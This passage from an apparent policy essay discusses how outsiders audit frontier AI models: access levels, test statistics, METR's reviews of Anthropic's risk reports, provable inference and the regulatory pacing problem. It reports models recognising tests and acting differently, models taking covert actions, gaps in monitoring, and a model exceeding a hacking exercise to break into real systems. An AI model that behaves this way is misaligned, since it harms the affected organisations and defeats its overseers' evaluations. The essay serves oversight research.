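- **"The model has no dangerous tendency that our tests missed."** The developer can't check this either. It knows what the model did in the tests and is guessing what it would do everywhere else.

A company could settle most of the second claim by opening its files, but not the third.

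### What each kind of access allows

Black-box access is enough to repeat a test, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least that. The auditor observes the system's own behaviour rather than a description of it, the company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, and the same test works on models built in quite different ways. But they accept that such an audit cannot establish what a developer intended or whether the developer follows good practice.

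*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the best-known case for giving auditors more than the ability to send requests to a model. An auditor limited to sending requests has to guess which wording will get past the safeguards. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate whether each small change to a request makes the model more or less likely to answer, and can search for attacks much more systematically. The auditor can also train the model a little further and see whether it starts writing attack code again. If it does, the model had learned to refuse but had not lost the ability, and anyone who stole the weights could undo the refusals in the same way.

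Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Why the model refused, and whether the company has a more capable model in-house |
| Black-box with visible reasoning | Also read the working that the model writes before it answers | Whether that working reflects what really produced the answer |
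| Weights and internal activity | Search for attacks by calculation, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, look for signs that it recognises a test | How the company uses and protects the model |
| Documents and staff | Read test records, security logs and minutes, and question the people who wrote them | Whether the records are complete, and any behaviour that nobody has looked for |

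In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mostly by sending it tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities because even 38 of its hardest software tasks were not hard enough. It thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

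METR (2026) got more information about Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR also had access to the model's reasoning for ten working days. The assessment was better informed, but it rested mainly on what Anthropic had told METR, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Giving outsiders more information can therefore make them rely more on the company's word, unless they can also check that information themselves.

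### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of real requests, and that a tester sends it *n* requests chosen independently from the same mix. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The same calculation showed how little a few years without a catastrophe would prove. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* clean tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, but cannot claim much more.

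After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A popular model might handle a billion requests a day, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to 300,000 failures a day.

Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure. At one cent each, they would cost $30 million, which a leading developer could afford. But each test of an agent that works for hours might cost $10, or $30 billion in total. The bound is therefore likely to be loosest for long, unsupervised tasks, the kind on which models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

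By the same arithmetic, one law can be much stricter than another with the same failure limit, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000. If the law presumes that a model complies until an auditor shows otherwise, a model that fails 3 times in 1,000 still has a 74 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. If the developer has to prove compliance, it needs about 3,000 passes in a row.

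A bad result is far more informative than a clean one, since a single failure proves that the model can fail. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With only 43 runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent, but that estimate is precise enough to show that there is a problem.

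### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Neither is usually true.

If a tester writes 100 requests and rewords each of them 100 times, that makes 10,000 tests. But a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse most of the others. If it treated all versions of a request alike, the tester would effectively have only 100 tests, and the bound would be 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

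The tests may also miss some kinds of use entirely. Suppose they represent 99.9 per cent of requests and tell us nothing about the rest. In the worst case the model fails on all of the rest, so the bound on the overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.0003 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0013

That is 1.3 million failures a day, most of them from the 0.1% of use that the tester never thought of. This worst case is very pessimistic, but running another million tests of the familiar kind would not lower the total below a million a day.

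Attackers make this worse because they deliberately search for requests that defeat the safeguards. If one phrasing in ten million works, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker keeps looking until they find it and may then post it online for others to use.

A test can also be harsher than ordinary use. In the institute's hacking exercise, the model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model might do if its safeguards failed, but the figure of 9 runs in 43 is weak evidence of how often customers would see the same thing.

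The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed are harder to interpret, even for people who agree on what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation might do things it would never do to a real company. But Claude might also have had enough clues to realise that the targets were real and carried on regardless. According to a critic whose complaints appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, but later walked the letter back.

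### Models that recognise tests

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers found the discrepancy, which more laboratory tests would not have exposed, by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

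An AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models are probably better at it.

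Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that models often behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from the user. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

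Anthropic now looks inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. Investigators read a model's internal activity during a simulated audit, and a judge scores whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. These figures come from Anthropic's own documentation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises that documentation for giving almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

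As a rough illustration, if a tester applied the 43 per cent figure to the 10,000 clean tests and discarded every test the model had recognised, 5,700 would remain. The bound would less than double, from 300,000 failures a day to about 526,000. But this calculation is valid only if the remaining tests are a fair sample of real use, and they may not be. A model is more likely to recognise a test when the request is extreme, so discarding those tests removes much of the evidence about the most dangerous requests. If the model recognises all of the extreme tests, the clean results provide no evidence of how it would treat a real request of that kind.

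Test designers could make their tests more realistic, but the incidents of 2026 have pushed them to make the tests less so. Like Anthropic, the UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects people outside the test, but may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

The closest equivalent to testing a car on the road is watching what models do for real customers and staff. Only the developer has records of this use, and many contain private conversations, so outsiders again need more than black-box access.

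### METR's review of October 2026

The fullest recent attempt to check a claim about missed tendencies concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One of its main subjects is misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It also considers severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely to have gone undetected in these models, and it expects monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm from milder kinds.

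Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low" as of July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes that the previous report had rated the risk "very low". Anthropic also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version leaves out, and did not inspect the company's systems to see whether the report was accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments,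 METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training that was supposed to give the models good aims.

Its doubts about the rest were serious. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This second doubt greatly reduces what a reassuring report is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader starts out 80 per cent sure that the risk is low. Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 95 per cent of the time if that were true, and 60 per cent of the time if the risk were actually high. After reading the verdict,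 the reader should be

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86 per cent

sure. That is only six points more than before, for 186 pages. If the methods would have missed a high risk only 5 per cent of the time, the reader could be almost 99 per cent sure.

The internal version also changed METR's view of one safeguard. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be a good reason to withhold them, because an account of what the monitors miss could help someone to evade them. But a careful reader of the public report would have come away with too favourable an impression, and would have had no way of knowing it without METR. (In a separate study published the same month, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.)

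METR agreed mainly because of the models' limited abilities, which are easier to test than their aims. But this reason becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. It also depends on the models having performed as well as they could in capability tests, and a few months earlier METR had been unable to find an upper limit for Mythos 5's abilities.

METR does not always agree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to update the public version along lines METR had already reviewed. No law required Anthropic to update the report or to ask for a review.

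### What closer access changed

Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so that METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. METR (2026) again received non-public evidence for a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from some exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

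In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still make them remove certain sensitive information.

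The first results appeared on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider with good access can therefore reach a more worrying conclusion than the company and publish it. It is unclear how much the access contributed, because METR had criticised the same part of the previous report with less access.

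According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public did not see a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it described the missing evidence as well as it could. Readers must now rely on METR's word rather than Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer, but no other expert can check its reasoning.

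A public authority could read the unredacted version without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend something close to this. The public would get a summary, and the full report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

Access did not remove all the uncertainty either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

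Companies are also sometimes wrong about their own operations. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemistry and biology. If an outsider had asked about those classifiers during that time, Anthropic would probably have given an honest but wrong answer. Interviews can't catch a mistake like this, but a tester who sent the right requests might have found the gap.

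Anthropic also missed one of its four break-ins at first. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had left out, and one of them contained the fourth case. Having to share the records led Anthropic to look again before METR had found anything.

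Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases as serious as the four. An outsider could not repeat this by hand, because reading only the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person more than 70 working years. If an auditor instead read 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random and found no incidents, the 3/*n* bound would still allow for incidents in up to 1 in 1,000 of them, or about 470,000.

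A better check would be for the auditor to hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Finding 99 out of 100 would be good evidence that the search catches incidents of that kind. It would provide little evidence about kinds of incidents the auditor had not imagined, or about transcripts the company left out of the search, as Anthropic did by accident the first time.

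### Proving which model answered

This testing is of no use if the company sells a different model from the one it showed the auditor. Something like this happened in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a popular ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed from the one the public could download. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed the ranking applied to the public model.

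Cryptography can let outsiders detect whether a developer has swapped one model for another. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, but the developer can't later change them without the change showing. Whenever the model answers a request, the developer also produces a proof, called a zkSNARK, that the answer came from running those exact weights on that request. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

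An auditor could test a model that has a published commitment, and a hospital could then use proofs to check that its own answers came from the same model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify that companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on a single H100, a common AI chip (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). At that rate, proving a 1,000-token answer takes about nine seconds. But no company would pay to prove every answer, because the overhead is still 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its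 provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

But a company may not have to prove every answer. If the developer records a commitment to all of its answers and then proves only the 1 in 1,000 that an auditor picks at random, the average overhead falls to between 7 and 10 per cent. If the developer had used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This is the 3/*n* bound again, and it helps the auditor here because a developer that doesn't know which answers will be checked can't behave well only on those.

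Verification through hardware takes less computation. Some AI chips can run a program in a sealed mode and sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software they loaded. Running in this mode usually slows a large model by only a few per cent. Apple already uses attestation on the servers that handle AI requests from its phones, and a phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has published. Apple built the system to protect privacy, but the same approach could identify a model.

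The checker still has to trust the chip and its maker. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from the protected hardware and forge attestations. Apple's customers are mainly worried about remote hackers and dishonest insiders, who would find this difficult. But an AI developer that wanted to deceive its auditor might own the building that houses the server, which would give it physical access. Auditors could respond with tamper-evident seals, cameras and inspections, but these would cost much more than checking a signature.

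Outsiders have worked inside a frontier developer's offices, and cryptographic proofs have succeeded on a large model that Meta released in April 2025, whose weights anyone can download. That model is well behind the best models of late 2026, and using the same proofs for a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users would be a much bigger job. The proofs would also have to cover the filters and instructions around the model, since a developer could switch off the classifier that blocks attack code without changing the weights.

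A proof attached to an answer also covers only models that answer outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it called "Model 2" and used only internally. No customer could have asked for a proof of what Model 2 was doing, and METR needed Anthropic to tell it that the model existed.

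## Can any of these tools keep up with new models?

Proving that an answer came from an audited model is of little use once the developer has replaced that model, and leading developers now replace their models every couple of months. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the rules and checks on it.

The British scholar David Collingridge described an early version of this problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee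 the air pollution.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's effects cannot know how much flexibility to buy. With most technologies, in Croy's view, people know something about the effects before it is too late to act.

Later experience is fairly encouraging. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that Collingridge's tension makes regulation harder but not impossible. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they started to clean them up, but they did catch up. They did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, and worse when its capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined. AI poses both kinds of problem. Hospitals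 are already familiar with computer break-ins, even if a new kind of model writes the code, but nobody has experience of a model escaping its developer's control. Catching up later works only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

The law may be getting slower as well. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that legislatures are often gridlocked, regulation has become rigid and courts move very slowly. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under none. Even proposals for faster regulation can be slow. Hadfield and Clark first posted their plan for regulatory markets in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. A law journal published the full version in 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.

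### One developer's releases in 2026

Anthropic's *Release notes* give dates for nearly all of the company's launches this year, but leave out Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the earliest retirement date of each current model exactly one year after its launch. For Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, which implies that it launched on 9 November 2026.

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Days as Anthropic's most capable widely available model |
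|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | 70 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | – |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 42 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 12 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | 84, including 19 when it was unavailable |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | – |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | – |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 69 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | – |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | – |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | – |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Still the most capable in early December |

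That is 12 models in about 40 weeks, not counting the Mythos models, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers. A new top model arrived every 55 days on average. This average slightly overstates the time auditors have, because Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work only three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out.

Other developers were just as busy releasing models. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, it ranked second of the 156 models Epoch AI was tracking. It has since fallen to 42nd of 248, according to the research group's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

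The next table compares this pace with how long some checks and rules have taken. The last column shows how many new top models would arrive in that time at one every 55 days.

| Tool | Example | Time | New top models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about risk as of July | About 3 months | 1 or 2 |
| Lawsuit | Garcia v. Character Technologies, from filing to settlement | 15 months | 8 |
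| Statute | California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 7 |
| Statute | EU AI Act, from proposal to adoption | 38 months | 21 |
| Technical standard | European standards for the AI Act, from the Commission's request in May 2023 to the target of late 2026 | 43 months | 24 |

The last column shows what a process of each length would miss if it started now. It doesn't show what each process missed in the past, because developers released models more slowly when the EU began work on its law.

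Anthropic launched four more public models between July and METR's review on 20 October. The review was probably less out of date than this suggests, because Anthropic's report also covered an internal model more capable than any it was then selling. Auditors have more time to assess a model when they can see it before its release.

### How much of the year an annual audit covers

Suppose a new top model arrives every *m* days, an audit starts on launch day and takes *d* days, and the auditor comes back every *T* days. As long as *d* is less than *m*, the latest audit describes the current top model for this share of the time:

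(m − d) ÷ T

If *m* is 55 days and audits are annual, an audit finished on launch day would cover 55 days of the year, or 15 per cent. A six-week audit starting at launch would cover 13 days, or about 4 per cent. An eight-week audit would cover no days, because the next model would already be out when the report appeared.

How much of the year an audit covers also depends on luck. A six-week audit of Fable 5 would have covered 42 days, or 12 per cent of the year, while the same audit of Opus 4.8 would have been out of date a month before it was finished. An audit that starts on a fixed date each year will usually begin partway through a model's life and so cover less time than the formula suggests.

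More frequent audits would only partly solve the problem. If a new top model came out every 55 days and the auditor took six weeks to examine each one, the latest report would describe the current model for only 13 of those days, or 24 per cent of the time. For the report to be always current, the auditor has to finish before each launch, and the developer has to wait. This is an argument for testing before release, whether a law or a contract requires it.

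The calculation is too pessimistic for some customers. Anthropic still listed 16 models as active in early December, including Opus 4.6, and it gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A hospital that wants an audited model can keep using the version the auditor tested, perhaps for a year or more. But someone trying to break into the hospital's systems will choose whichever model is most useful for that, which may well be the newest one.

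A product's behaviour can also change while its underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that the company updated Fable 5's biology safeguards while the model was on sale, to reduce false alarms. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model usually answers instead. At Fable 5's launch, Opus 4.8 took flagged requests in both cybersecurity and biology, but for Fable 5.2, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. To learn how the product handles a dangerous question, an auditor therefore has to test at least two models and the filter that chooses between them, and the company can change any of these without changing the product's name.

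Other findings last much longer. If an auditor confirms that only 40 employees can copy the model's weights, a new model doesn't make that false. A finding that the safety team can delay a launch also holds, at least until the company reorganises. An annual audit is reasonable for findings like these.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would track what can change daily, such as a model's configuration and its responses to requests.

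Each certificate would also list the conditions it depends on. For the developer with the attack code problem, it might state that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests succeed, provided that the developer keeps the same model version, filters and access rules. If the developer loosened a filter, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. The developer would have to warn the auditor of such changes in advance. Information security and aviation already work in a similar way. An aviation company, for example, has to apply to amend its approval if it makes changes that mean it no longer meets the requirements.

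The hard part is deciding which changes are big enough to need a new review. Accountants have thresholds for when an error in a company's books is material, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on what the threshold should be for AI. If every launch triggered a six-week review, Anthropic's 12 launches in 40 weeks would have needed 72 weeks of auditing. Two teams could manage that for one developer, but there are few qualified auditors. If only larger changes triggered a review, a series of small ones might add up to a different product that nobody had reviewed.

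Automated monitoring faces the same trade-off. Suppose a monitor sends the model 1,000 requests for attack code a day, and the certified failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Over five days, the monitor should record about 5 failures. If 10 failures set off an alarm, the monitor has a 93 per cent chance of detecting within five days that the true rate has tripled, but it will also give a false alarm about twice a year. If the alarm needs 15 failures, false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor misses a tripling nearly half the time. Running more tests would reduce both false alarms and missed changes, though a developer could also train its model to refuse the requests the monitor tends to send.

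When a certificate expires, customers can see that the old finding no longer applies, whereas a stale report left on a website could mislead them. But the developer can still sell the changed model unless a customer's contract or a law requires a valid certificate. If a law such as Illinois's relies on yearly audits alone, a developer could comply and still spend most of the year selling a top model that no auditor had examined.

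### Laws that arrive late

The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed to one in 2026. Most of these requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

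The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies doing most of the work, were originally due to finish by April 2025. In October 2025 they approved shortcuts meant to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026, which would still have been after the duties took effect. Companies could have tried to comply without the standards, but only by guessing what a regulator would accept.

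The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and rely on a code of practice instead of formal standards. Independent experts started drafting the code in autumn 2024, with comments from companies and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late but less than a year after drafting began and three weeks before the duties took effect.

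Colorado's legislators have changed their minds more often. In May 2024 the state became the first in America to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. The governor signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that imposes weaker duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after the governor signed the original.

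Better models had little to do with either delay. Colorado's legislators were arguing about cost and who should be responsible for discrimination, and they would have had much the same argument if AI had not improved since 2024. So some of what people call the pacing problem is ordinary political disagreement, which a more flexible statute won't remove. Delay also gives companies more time to lobby for a weaker law.

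### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can act within days if it already has the legal power. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. On 12 June the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

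Three days is faster than any audit, lawsuit or standard in the table above, or the White House accord. This is strong evidence against the idea that binding rules are always too slow for AI. But the order was quick because Congress had passed the underlying export law years earlier. It also worked because Anthropic runs both models on servers it controls. No order could have recalled a model like Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights people had already downloaded.

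The order was imprecise because it sorted users by nationality, which is a weak predictor of who is likely to attack a hospital. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian nurse in Boston. Customers normally get 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a model, but this time they got almost none.

It is also unclear whether the order was justified. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted it after reviewing national security concerns. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the government never explained the order and that Anthropic still hadn't been told the reason when it ended.

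The government may have had grounds for concern. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, without finding one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Nobody outside the government can tell whether this was the reason, or whether the concern had anything to do with safety testing. If the government had said that it would block any model with a known universal jailbreak, every developer would have learned what to fix.

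Unpublished criteria also weaken the order as a deterrent. Suppose that being careful costs a developer $40 million, as in the earlier example, and that a suspension would cost it $300 million. If carelessness raises the chance of a suspension from 5 to 20 per cent, being careful saves the developer

(0.20 − 0.05) × $300 million = $45 million

so it is worth the cost. But if the developer can't tell what leads to a suspension, it might put the chance at 12 per cent whatever it does. It then expects to lose $36 million either way and gains nothing from being careful. It might do better to spend the money on lobbyists.

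Secrecy also lets the government withdraw a product to punish a company for its politics, and outsiders will struggle to tell when it has done so. Officials could publish their general criteria and still keep a particular weakness from hackers by giving the details to the company and a judge in confidence. An emergency order could also lapse after, say, 30 days unless the government justified it. The June order lasted 18 days, so that limit would not have affected it.

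### Whether promises are any faster

The White House accord's first deadlines, which Stan lists, fall on 31 December 2026, 93 days after the six companies signed it. In the first six weeks after the signing, Anthropic alone launched Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and the accord sets no deadline for an auditor to examine either model.

This is still much faster than a new statute. California's SB 53 took about nine months to go from introduction to the governor's signature, and another three to take effect. But after those 12 months, California's largest developers had duties backed by fines, while the accord's signatories will have an auditor under contract after three months.

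A company acting alone can move faster than a standards body or a legislature, as Anthropic did when it cut off internet access for its internal evaluations. Voluntary promises take longer when several rivals have to agree on the details, which is also one of the things that slows standards bodies and legislatures. Binding rules can also work quickly when an official uses a power that already exists. Anything new that several parties have to accept takes months or years, whether or not it is binding.

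### Fixing the duty and updating the detail

Legislators can avoid some of the delay by writing a lasting duty and letting someone else update the technical details. The simplest version ties the duty to an event. California requires a large developer to publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. If Anthropic launches 12 such models in a year, the duty applies 12 times without legislators having to amend the law. Laws that don't mention AI can last even longer. California sued OpenAI under existing law four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

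Numerical thresholds go out of date faster than legal duties. The European Commission can change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and they can extend that by another three. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's method is quicker, but a model could still be released and replaced during the objection period.

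In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Marchant suggests several ways to keep laws current, such as faster rule-making, compulsory periodic reviews, rules based on principles, and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider an outdated rule, but it also lets opponents end a good rule just by preventing a vote.

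The parts of a law also have to change together. Marchant gives the example of American air pollution law. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its ozone standard up to date, but tied the cleanup deadlines to the standard in force at the time. When the agency adopted a new standard in 1997, the old deadlines no longer fit, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. An AI law could fail in the same way if it let a regulator update the test for dangerous models but tied the required safeguards to scores on the old test.

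Europe's experience with standards also suggests putting a rough default in the statute as a precaution. The law could forbid companies to release a model that complies with more than 1 in 1,000 requests for attack code, on a test the regulator chooses, and this threshold would hold until the regulator adopts a better one. The default might be wrong, but the duty would apply even if the standards were late, and a company that disliked the number would have a reason to help finish its replacement. The regulator's power to replace the default needs some limits, because changing 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would undo most of the law without a vote in the legislature.

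## Are binding rules enforced?

Keeping a law up to date achieves little if nobody checks who is complying with it. The laws on frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These tools include software that ranks CVs or scores recorded interviews.

### What New York City requires

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

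The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group that the tool selects most often. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Group | Candidates | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 75 | 25% | 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 |

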